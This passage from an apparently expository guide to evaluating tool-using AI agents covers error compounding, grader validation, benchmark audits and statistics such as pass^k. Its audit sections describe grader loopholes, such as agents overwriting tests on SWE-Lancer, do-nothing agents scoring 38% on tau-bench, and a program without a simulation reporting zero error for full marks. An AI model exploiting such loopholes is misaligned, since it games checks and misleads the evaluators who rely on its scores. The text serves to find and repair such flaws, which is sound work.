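Much of that drop comes from the scoring. After one error, the model holds a wrong value and cannot work out the values in the reference, so every later call counts as wrong even if the model handles it sensibly. None of 580 such steps led back to the reference. When Noorain and colleagues instead scored each call on whether it followed correctly from the value the model actually held, accuracy after an error was only 15% lower for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% lower for another small model. Both figures are very uncertain, but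 they suggest that errors make later errors somewhat more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, fit this pattern, although deciding which steps were wrong was partly subjective.

Steps can also become harder just because the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

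Differences in difficulty between tasks have the opposite effect and raise the completion rate above what the average step accuracy would suggest. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right in half of the tasks and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the failures are concentrated in the harder half, so the agent completes 65% of ten-step tasks instead of 60%, and 31% of fifty-step tasks instead of 8%.

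These effects are hard to separate using final results alone. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a constant failure rate per minute of human working time, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. According to Zhao, Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same decline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law, and notes that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

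### Finding the first invalid call

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oracle, recorded where runs first went wrong and whether they later succeeded. A prefix, the first *k* calls of a run, is executable if every call names an available tool, has valid arguments, uses values that exist and meets the tool's conditions at that moment. A program checks this by replaying the calls or reading the execution record, without a reference sequence or a model judge.

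In one example, an agent tries to delete a contact by phone number, but the tool requires the contact's identifier and rejects the call. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The task succeeds, but the first invalid call is at step 1.

Rezaeian and colleagues used 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL V3 (50 of each of four types), 200 from ToolSandbox, and all 164 airline and retail tasks in the main split of tau3-bench. They ran three models with four kinds of agent, once per task, for a total of 6,768 runs. The basic agent, ReAct, chooses each action after seeing the last result. Another writes a plan but needn't follow it, a third uses its plan to guide its actions, and the fourth does the same after a second model call has checked the plan. The results for three of these agents with GPT-5.4 were:

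| Benchmark | Agent | Runs with no invalid call | Success after an invalid call | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V3 | ReAct | 69% | 0% of 61 runs | 61% |
| BFCL V3 | Plan | 47% | 88% of 106 | 94% |
| BFCL V3 | Checked plan | 94% | 0% of 12 | 94% |
| ToolSandbox | ReAct | 74% | 27% of 52 | 59% |
| ToolSandbox | Plan | 48% | 73% of 103 | 69% |
| ToolSandbox | Checked plan | 94% | 15% of 13 | 63% |
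| tau3-bench | ReAct | 95% | 22% of 9 | 43% |
| tau3-bench | Plan | 93% | 25% of 12 | 51% |
| tau3-bench | Checked plan | 93% | 27% of 11 | 46% |

On BFCL, the two planning agents had the same overall success, but one made an invalid call in more than half of its runs and the other in 6%. On tau3-bench, checking the plan did not clearly help, perhaps because a plan soon goes out of date when a customer keeps replying.

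The simple model does badly here because it assumes one repair rate. Across the three models, success after an invalid call on BFCL ranged from 0% to 90%, depending mainly on the kind of agent. These rates are per run rather than per error, so they aren't exactly the *r* in the formula, but no single value would fit such a range. The high rates may partly reflect harmless errors, since a call that the tool rejects without changing anything is easy to retry.

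The tau3-bench results show a bigger problem, because multiplying the chances that each call is valid predicts 95% success for ReAct, but the agent completed only 43% of the tasks. More than half of the runs with no invalid calls still failed, since a valid call can be the wrong one. Multiplication could still work if it used the chance that each step was right, but testing whether calls are valid doesn't measure that.

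### FuncBenchGen: varying one difficulty at a time

Scenarios differ in many ways, so it's hard to tell whether an agent failed because the task was long or because the tools were confusing. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents FuncBenchGen, which generates artificial tasks and lets an evaluator vary these factors separately.

FuncBenchGen builds each task from a hidden graph of functions, with an arrow wherever one function needs another's output. Booking a taxi for after a tour has the same structure, since the agent must find the hotel before it can find nearby tours, and choose a tour before it can schedule the taxi. The model gets only the function descriptions and some starting values, and has to compute a target value. FuncBenchGen creates the functions at test time and gives them random names such as `func_yep`, so a model can't have memorized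 the answers. A function given the wrong input returns a random wrong number instead of an error message.

The evaluator chooses the number of required calls, the length of the longest chain of dependencies, and the number and type of distractors, which are functions the solution doesn't need. Connected distractors take values that the real solution produces, so they look relevant. Some of the main results, averaged over the other settings, were:

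| Required calls | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | 46.5% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

If calls were independent and equally difficult, doubling their number would square the success rate. By this rule, GPT-5 should have solved 53% of the ten-call tasks, but it solved 38%. Going from ten calls to twenty, the rule predicts 15% for GPT-5, which is almost exactly the actual rate. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, it predicts 2% at twenty calls, but the actual rate was 6%.

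The good fit for GPT-5 may be a coincidence, because success depends on more than the number of calls. Among tasks with ten required calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of those with the shortest maximum chain length, but fewer than 30% of those with a medium one. Connected distractors lowered most models' scores, while unconnected ones slightly raised GPT-5's.

GPT-5 never called a function that didn't exist or gave the wrong number of inputs. In about 80% of its faulty calls, it used a value it hadn't yet obtained, and in the rest it used a wrong value. Maekawa and colleagues then made every function repeat all the values found so far. This gave GPT-5 no new information, but it raised its success on five-call tasks with connected distractors from 62.5% to 81.3%.

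These models are more than a year old, so newer ones would probably score much higher. The tasks also have no customer, policy or meaningful tool names. FuncBenchGen is better for finding out what makes long tasks difficult than for choosing an agent for a shop.

### Does one score predict the other?

There is little direct evidence, and nobody seems to have published the obvious comparison, rank correlations between BFCL's categories and tau-bench. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairly similar comparison. It averages models' scores on nine agent benchmarks and compares the resulting ranking with the rankings on four others, including BFCL V4 and tau2-bench. Kendall's tau was 0.43 with BFCL V4, based on seven models, and 0.33 with tau2-bench, based on six. The 95% intervals run from −0.28 to 0.84 and from −0.52 to 0.85, so these figures are weak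 evidence either way.

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analyzed the BFCL scores of 109 models and found that the benchmark's 20 categories formed seven groups, with simple calls, multi-turn tasks and abstaining in separate ones. One abstaining category correlated negatively with most of the others. Yet when they analyzed individual items instead of category averages, a single general ability explained 81% of the variation. Strong models thus tend to do well in all categories, but *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can be almost perfect on BFCL's basic single-turn tests and still fail the multi-turn categories.

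Some studies compare process and outcome within the same benchmark. In *TerraBench* (2026), where agents analyze data about the Earth, scores for choosing tools and for ordering calls each correlated at about 0.36 with the accuracy of the final number, while scores for arguments correlated at only 0.19. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that most models were less likely to complete a task when they made more tool-call errors.

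A study at the communications company Dialpad shows that component scores can improve while agents still fail most whole workflows. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on customer-support conversations. The average share of correct next actions, given a correct history, rose from 28.5% to 47.7%. But when the models had to continue from their own actions, the best one completed only 8 of 77 workflows that needed tools, and a model judge found that none of the models fully succeeded on any.

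The combined score hid weak tool use because most of the gain came from better text replies. Even the best model matched the reference tool call exactly only 18% of the time, and a separate score for tool calls would have revealed this weakness. The full-workflow test also required exact reference calls, so it may have rejected valid alternatives. The study is good evidence against averaging scores for different abilities, but weaker evidence against component tests in general.

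Song and colleagues make the best case that cheap tests can predict scores on expensive ones. From 19 benchmarks, including BFCL, they selected the items whose scores best predicted results on GAIA and three software benchmarks. For models left out of the fitting, the predictions were off by less than 4 points on average and were right about which of two models was better about 85% of the time. Such predictions are useful for deciding which models to test fully.

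But the experiment covered only 14 models and didn't include tau-bench. The choice of items also matters a great deal. *APTBench* (2025) compared scores on five ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding with scores on agent benchmarks, including tau2-bench, and found weak, mostly negative correlations. A formula fitted to existing models could also fail for a new one with unusual training, such as a small model specialized in function calls. And an item can predict a score without testing the skills behind it, since a mathematics question may be predictive only because stronger models tend to do better on both.

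### A combined suite

The headline score should come from whole scenarios, because only a complete run tests whether the agent keeps track of its work, recovers from errors and finishes the job. The scenarios should cover different kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

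Component tests can then explain the failures. When a scenario fails, the evaluator finds the first wrong step, saves the conversation and state just before it, and runs that step again several times. If the agent usually fails from there, a second version with a short, correct history helps to locate the cause:

- If it still fails, the model probably lacks the ability, or the tool's description is unclear.
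- If it now succeeds, the likely cause is something in the longer history, such as a misleading result or too many values to track.

Both versions can join the component suite, which then grows out of real failures. After a change, the evaluator can choose what to run as follows:

| What changed | Run first | Then run |
|---|---|---|
| The model | All component tests | All scenarios |
| The prompt | Tests of abstaining and planning, and of anything the new wording mentions | A fixed sample of every kind of scenario, then all of them before release |
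| A tool's name, description or parameters | Tests of choosing that tool or a similar one, and of filling in its arguments | Every scenario that involves either tool |
| What a tool does or returns | The reference solutions, to confirm that they still work, then tests of reading its results | Every scenario that uses the tool |
| The scaffold | A few component tests, to catch parser faults | All scenarios, especially long ones |

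A clear drop on the component tests is a good reason to stop and investigate before running the scenarios. Good component scores aren't enough to approve a change, though. If component scores fall while scenario scores hold steady, the agent may be making more errors and repairing them, as GPT-5.4 did when it followed unchecked plans on BFCL. The extra errors may be acceptable if a failed call wastes only a little time, but not if it charges a customer's card.

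## Testing the grader before trusting its scores

Component tests and scenarios both depend on graders that may have bugs. An evaluator can find many of these bugs before testing any agent by giving the grader runs whose correct verdict is already known. Zhang and colleagues, who built Veritas, use four kinds of test run:

- the reference solution, which must pass
- a no-op, which does nothing and must fail
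- near-misses, which fall just short of correct and must fail
- equivalents, which are correct but differ from the reference and must pass

It's easy to make near-misses from the reference by leaving out a step or changing an argument slightly. Adding a harmless lookup instead gives a version equivalent to the reference.

### Test runs for the two-order example

Three simple graders could score the two-order task. The first requires exactly the five reference calls, in order. The second compares the whole database, and the third is looser and checks only the relevant fields.

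| Test run | Right verdict | Exact calls | Whole database | Relevant fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: the five calls, with the customer's yes before the changes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No-op: no calls and no messages | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Near-miss: never updates B's address | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Near-miss: also changes the default address | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |
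| Near-miss: makes both changes without asking | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** |
| Equivalent: reads B before A | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Equivalent: writes "48 Elm St." | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass |

The verdicts in bold are wrong. All three graders score the reference and the no-op correctly, so those two runs alone would reveal none of the faults. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that collections of coding tasks usually run only those two checks.

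A good suite has at least one near miss for each condition in the success criterion, so this task needs at least seven. If the grader searches the agent's messages for required information, the evaluator should also add a run that prints everything in the database.

### The five gates

The test runs can be faulty too. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a suite only after it has passed a series of checks, which they call gates:

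1. The grader passes the reference solution in the evaluator's own environment. If the reference fails because of the environment, the evaluator sets the task aside instead of blaming the grader.
2. The grader passes some test runs and fails others. This catches a grader that always gives the same verdict.
3. Deleting any single check from the grader changes the verdict on at least one test run. Otherwise the suite can't show whether that check works.
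4. A person investigates every run whose verdict differs from the intended one, and decides whether the run or the grader is at fault. Nobody may simply drop the run.
5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

A program can do everything except the investigation in gate 4:

```python
def check_grader(checks, runs):                 # runs: name -> (run, should_pass)
    def verdicts(active):
        return {name: all(c(run) for c in active)
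                for name, (run, _) in runs.items()}

    v = verdicts(checks)
    assert v["reference"]                                     # gate 1
    assert True in v.values() and False in v.values()         # gate 2
    for check in checks:                                      # gate 3
        assert verdicts([c for c in checks if c is not check]) != v
    assert verdicts(checks) == v == verdicts(checks)          # gate 5
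    return [name for name, (_, ok) in runs.items() if v[name] != ok]   # for gate 4
```

This version only regrades saved runs, while Zhang and colleagues also repeat the runs. In the two-order example, gate 3 fails if no test run changes something it shouldn't, because only such a run depends on the check for condition 3.

Gate 4 takes the most work, but skipping it can badly distort the results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of the reference result by cutting its script short or corrupting an output file. The official tests passed 44 of them. When these were reviewed by hand, 34 still met every requirement, some because the cut had removed only a printed message or nothing at all, and the other ten were real false passes.

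### Why a grader can pass the gates and still be wrong

The gates show that a grader handles the runs in the suite, but agents will produce others. No tau2-bench task rejected any of Zhang and colleagues' equivalent runs, though those runs differ from the reference only in harmless additions such as an extra lookup, and real agents' runs vary much more.

Testing a grader with a reference run can also miss a wrong answer key if the run is built from that key. In the tau2-bench task, the grader searches for "1628" instead of the correct answer, $708, so such a run would contain "1628" and pass.

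In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report finding 28 defects in their own graders and test materials while building ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents restore broken software or write engineering programs from a specification. Of these defects, 24 caused false fails and two caused false passes. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. One reference program, a simulator of industrial controllers, updated its outputs one cycle later than the specification required. The expected outputs came from that same program, so it matched them perfectly. They found the error only when three models produced identical logs that were all one cycle earlier.

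Liu, Dai and colleagues recommend three further checks:

- **Solve each case by the method the specification prescribes.** This revealed four error limits that the prescribed method could not meet.
- **Look for wrong answers that agree.** When several models independently give the same answer and it differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong. It isn't always: four models once agreed on an area that differed from a correct reference, because the grader and the reference had treated a self-crossing shape differently.
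- **Recalculate anything the agent reports about its own work.** In a fluid-dynamics task, a 134-line program with no simulation in it copied formulas from the specification, reported an error of zero and got full marks.

They also suggest working out a few expected answers by hand, which would have caught the late outputs.

### What the test runs found

Zhang and colleagues tested the graders for 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench. They say that a grader has full power if it gives the right verdict on every test run:

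| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Full power | 89 |
| Fails the no-op but passes at least one near-miss | 33 |
| The reference changes nothing in the database, so the no-op passes the database comparison | 24 |

The other 57 tasks therefore lack full power. On 33 of them, the graders failed to catch at least one near-miss, and they caught only 53% of near-misses on average. Some of the near-misses they didn't catch may be skipped lookups, which leave the database unchanged.

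To test DeepSWE's graders, Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from each task's reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these reduced patches still got full marks. They treat every such patch as incomplete, but some of the removed blocks may have contained only comments or redundant code. When they removed single lines instead, reduced patches got full marks on 50 tasks, and on at least 18 of those the missing line was a comment or documentation. Zhang and colleagues still consider DeepSWE's graders the strongest they examined.

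On Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 graders passed a wrong result or failed a correct one. One of them gave full marks when every transaction belonged to an "unknown customer". On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues could test the graders for only 33 of 66 tasks, mainly because the reference solution did not pass in their environment. The graders for six of those 33 tasks passed a defective result.

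These counts show which mistakes a grader can miss, but not how often agents make them. A third of DeepSWE's tasks could have gaps in their tests even if few real patches wrongly passed because of them, as Datacurve's estimate of 0.3% false passes would imply. TestJack's much higher figure suggests that agents make such mistakes fairly often.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

An earlier audit covered more kinds of benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements:

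- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is supposed to test.
- Outcome validity means that a pass shows that the agent really succeeded.

If a website has changed so much that even a capable agent can't pass, the task has a validity problem, called task validity. Weak tests that accept a wrong patch are a problem of outcome validity. The distinction helps an evaluator decide whether to repair the task or the grader, though some faults fit both descriptions.

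Zhu and colleagues turned these requirements into a checklist, with a third part on how benchmarks report their results. They applied it to SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, tau-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the effects were large:

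| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench airline | An unchanged database counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| tau-bench airline | Some tasks search the agent's messages for text from the database | An agent that also prints the whole database scores 40% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
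| KernelBench | Random test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness looks about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Text search ignores wrong extra content, and a model judge accepts empty answers | Scores look 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release | One agent's score looks 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent passed tasks where the agent should refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Its score of 38% is higher than 13 of the 26 results on *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton's leaderboard for the original tasks, including one of 30% for GPT-5.

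Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. For one attack, which makes a database pause, the grader looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database's log. An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its request, even if the database didn't execute it. This flaw had raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

### What benchmark maintainers have repaired

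The repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* includes a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on tau-bench, and repairs for the 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks that website changes had broken. Its suggested fix for SWE-Lancer is to lock the tests inside two nested archives, but keeping them off the agent's machine until the agent has finished would be safer.

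*SABER* (2025), a study from Amazon, re-audited tau-bench's airline and retail tasks and released a corrected version. A common fault in the retail tasks was that the customer wanted to pay "with the credit card" but had several on file. Sierra used many of *SABER*'s corrections in tau3-bench.

That release still gives credit for doing nothing, though. Zhang and colleagues' no-op agent got full marks on 23 of its airline tasks. If the airline set still has its original 50 tasks, that agent would score 46%, which is higher than before. Correcting the expected actions doesn't fix the problem on tasks where the correct action is to change nothing.

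Terminal-Bench has had more thorough repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, which were corrected in version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the largest gains came from tasks that had failed because outside software had changed, resources were too limited or the instructions were wrong. After the repairs, at least one agent had solved every task.

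### Requiring an executed counterexample

Reading a grader's code turns up many suspected faults, some of which aren't real. When a language model audited the graders of Agents' Last Exam, it reported 723 suspected faults, and only 158 survived a review by another model. Zhang and colleagues ran counterexamples for 70 of those 158. They confirmed 36 and disproved two. Nearly all of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks.

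Zhang, Xu and colleagues required evidence from running code in their November 2026 audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. To find false fails, two models compared every assertion in the new tests with the task description. If either model flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct fix, coding agents wrote a fix that followed the description but differed from the reference in that detail. The task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it rated it reasonable. When the models' verdicts differed, each reviewed the other's fixes, which cleared 171 tasks.

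The audit found that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) rejected a correct fix. In one of them, a test relied on a private method and a private flag that the description never mentioned. On one task, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues confirmed a false pass only when a script gave the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the agent's patch. That difference meant the patch had broken something that used to work. On the tasks that remained after the audit, 26.1% of 1,854 different passing patches were confirmed as false passes. The true share may be higher, because this method can't detect a patch that leaves part of the work undone but breaks nothing.

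Running the tests proves that they reject a particular fix, but someone has to judge whether the fix is reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect assertions without knowing the models' verdicts, and for 33 of them, both agreed that the task left the detail open. The 55% figure is therefore less certain than the rejections themselves.

An evaluator who can't audit every task should start with the ones that no agent solves. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes for 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

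### Separating agent failures from grader errors and broken tasks

When a run fails, the evaluator needs to know whether the agent, the grader or the task caused the failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this distinction for 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two models from different companies labeled every run independently. Two groups of people then labeled all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' labels.

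| Benchmark | Failed runs | Agent failure | Grader error | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Grader errors and broken tasks together account for 15.3% of the failures, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. The two problems need different repairs. In a WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader rejected the list. The evaluator can fix that grader and regrade the saved run. An OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a machine with no battery. Regrading won't help there, so the evaluator has to repair or remove the task. In the AssistantBench failures, the agents were stopped by problems such as search errors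 and checks that the user is human.

The 16 grader errors are 10.7% of failed runs. The share of correct runs that the grader fails depends on the agent's score. Suppose 10.7% of an agent's failures are grader errors and all its passes are right. If its official score is 40%, the grader has failed about 14% of its correct runs. If the score is 80%, the share is less than 3%. Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passing runs, so their audit can't show whether the benchmarks' scores are too high or too low overall.

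### How grader errors change a score

Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, *a* the share of its correct runs that the grader fails, and *b* the share of its wrong runs that the grader passes. The official score *q* includes the correct runs that pass and the wrong runs that pass:

*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

With 20% false fails and 5% false passes, two agents with true rates of 60% and 70% get these scores:

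0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.500

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.575

Both scores are too low, and the gap between the agents has shrunk from 10 points to 7.5. To recover the true rate, first collect the terms that contain *p*:

*q* = *b* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

For the first agent, this is (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.60. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

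The correction depends on how accurately the two error rates are estimated. If an evaluator estimates *a* as 20% from 50 correct runs, the margin of error is about 11 points. The first agent's corrected score could then be anywhere from 52% to 70%, even if its official score and *b* were exact. When *a* + *b* is close to 1, the grader passes correct and wrong runs at nearly the same rate, and the formula divides by almost zero. The formula can also give a negative success rate, for example when the official score is 3% with 5% false passes.

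A more common problem is that the error rates differ between agents. Suppose the second agent often takes unusual but valid routes, so the grader fails 30% of its correct runs instead of 20%. Its official score is then

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.505,

almost the same as the first agent's. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates gives 60% and 61%, which hides nearly all of the 10-point difference.

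Error rates also vary between tasks, as the 74% and 20% in the SWE-Gym sample suggest, so rates from easy tasks can't correct scores on hard ones. Rates from hand-made near-misses are also unsuitable for correcting scores. The tau2-bench graders missed 47% of the near-misses, but they might miss far more or far fewer of an agent's real mistakes.

The best correction is to repair the grader and regrade the saved runs. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator can have people review a random sample of each agent's passes and another of its failures. If reviewers reject a share *r* of the passes and accept a share *g* of the failures, the corrected score is

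*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*g*.

For the first agent, reviewers would be expected to reject about 4% of the passes and accept about 24% of the failures, which gives a corrected pass rate of 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.60. Each agent's correction comes from its own runs, so this method doesn't assume that the grader's error rates are the same for every agent.

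## Combining repeated runs into a reported score

Even with a perfect grader, one run per task gives an unreliable score, because the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An agent that scores 33% in one run may therefore be no better than one that scores 31%.

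Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, since the software that runs a model rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it groups requests. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. That led to different file searches, and only one run solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also change how many tasks an agent solves. One model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, and its results varied equally between runs at both temperatures. It's better to test at the temperature the agent will use and run each task several times.

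### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the chance that all *k* succeed, have these unbiased estimators:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formulas give the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts in which at least one attempt succeeds, or in which all of them do.

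The pass@k estimator comes from HumanEval. Earlier researchers had generated exactly *k* programs per problem and checked whether any passed, which gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with tau-bench because a customer-service agent has to get the same request right repeatedly.

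With six successes in eight attempts, the results are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt rate | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| pass@2 | 1 − 1/28 | 0.96 |
| pass^2 | 15/28 | 0.54 |
| pass^4 | 15/70 | 0.21 |

Eight attempts form 28 pairs. One pair consists of two failures, and 15 consist of two successes. In Python:

```python
from math import comb

def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    return 1 - comb(n - c, k) / comb(n, k)

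def pass_hat_k(n, c, k):
    return comb(c, k) / comb(n, k)
```

The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, here 0.75⁴ = 0.32, overestimates pass^4 on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains why. If the agent's true success rate is 0.75, its true pass^4 is 0.32. But the evaluator sees only eight attempts per batch, and a lucky batch raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Over many batches, the estimator averages 0.32 and the shortcut averages 0.39.

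The evaluator should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose one agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of passing each task. Both have a single-attempt rate of 50%, but pass^4 is 50% for the first agent and 6% for the second. In Yao and colleagues' results, GPT-4o had a single-attempt rate of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%.

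### Which number suits which use

The single-attempt rate is the right number for a user who makes a request once and accepts the result. It should usually be the main score.

pass@k is useful when a reliable check can pick out the good attempt, such as a complete set of tests that a developer runs before accepting a patch. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of *k* attempts, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. Their best model solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one program each, and 77.5% when the hidden tests chose from 100. When they chose the program to which the model itself gave the highest average probability, only 44.5% passed. An evaluator who reports pass@100 for a product with no such check is promising results that users won't get.

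pass^k is the better measure when every customer must be served correctly. If an agent has a pass^4 of 0.21 on the two-order task, four customers with that request have only about a one-in-five chance of all being served correctly. The evaluator should make more than *k* attempts per task, because with exactly *k* the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1.

The three measures can lead to different conclusions about the same change. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Its single-attempt success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five kinds of business. With five attempts per task, the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which helps a customer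 who asks once but makes little difference to someone who can check 20 attempts.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on the 26 clean airline tasks from tau-bench. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's consistency is

(2*p* − 1)².

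The consistency score for a task is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half of the time. Consistency stayed low even in recent models with much higher success rates, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, the score means little without the success rate. It is also somewhat too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that passes at random half of the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

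Repeating an identical request doesn't test everything that varies in real use. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each request in five ways, and many models did worse, although most handled tool errors well. An evaluator who wants pass^k to predict how customers will fare should include such variations.

### How uncertain is a score?

With one attempt per task, the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* tasks is

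SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error beside every score. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the interval is about plus or minus 3.5 points. On 26 tasks it would be about 15 points.

This interval treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger collection of similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the system does on exactly these tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all tasks like them. Evaluators often confuse the two, and generalized accuracy is harder to estimate.

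Suppose an agent always passes 360 of the 500 tasks, never passes 60, and passes the other 80 half of the time. Its average score is 80%. Only the 80 unstable tasks make the score vary between runs, but a different set of 500 tasks might also contain more or fewer hard ones. If *v* is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) within each task, and *m* is the number of attempts per task, then

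SE² = *w* / (*mn*) for these tasks, and

SE² = (*v* + *w*/*m*) / *n* for similar tasks.

Here *v* is 0.12 and *w* is 0.04, which gives these 95% margins:

| Attempts per task | These 500 tasks | Similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 5 | ±0.8 | ±3.1 |
| Very many | almost 0 | ±3.0 |

Running each task more times helps a great deal in measuring an agent's performance on a fixed benchmark, but it hardly helps in predicting performance on new tasks. Spending the money on writing more tasks improves that prediction more.

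A common mistake is to treat five attempts at each of 500 tasks as 2,500 independent results. This gives a margin of error of 1.6 points, which is wrong for either question. When Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, this mistake made the standard error for similar tasks too small by a factor of almost three.

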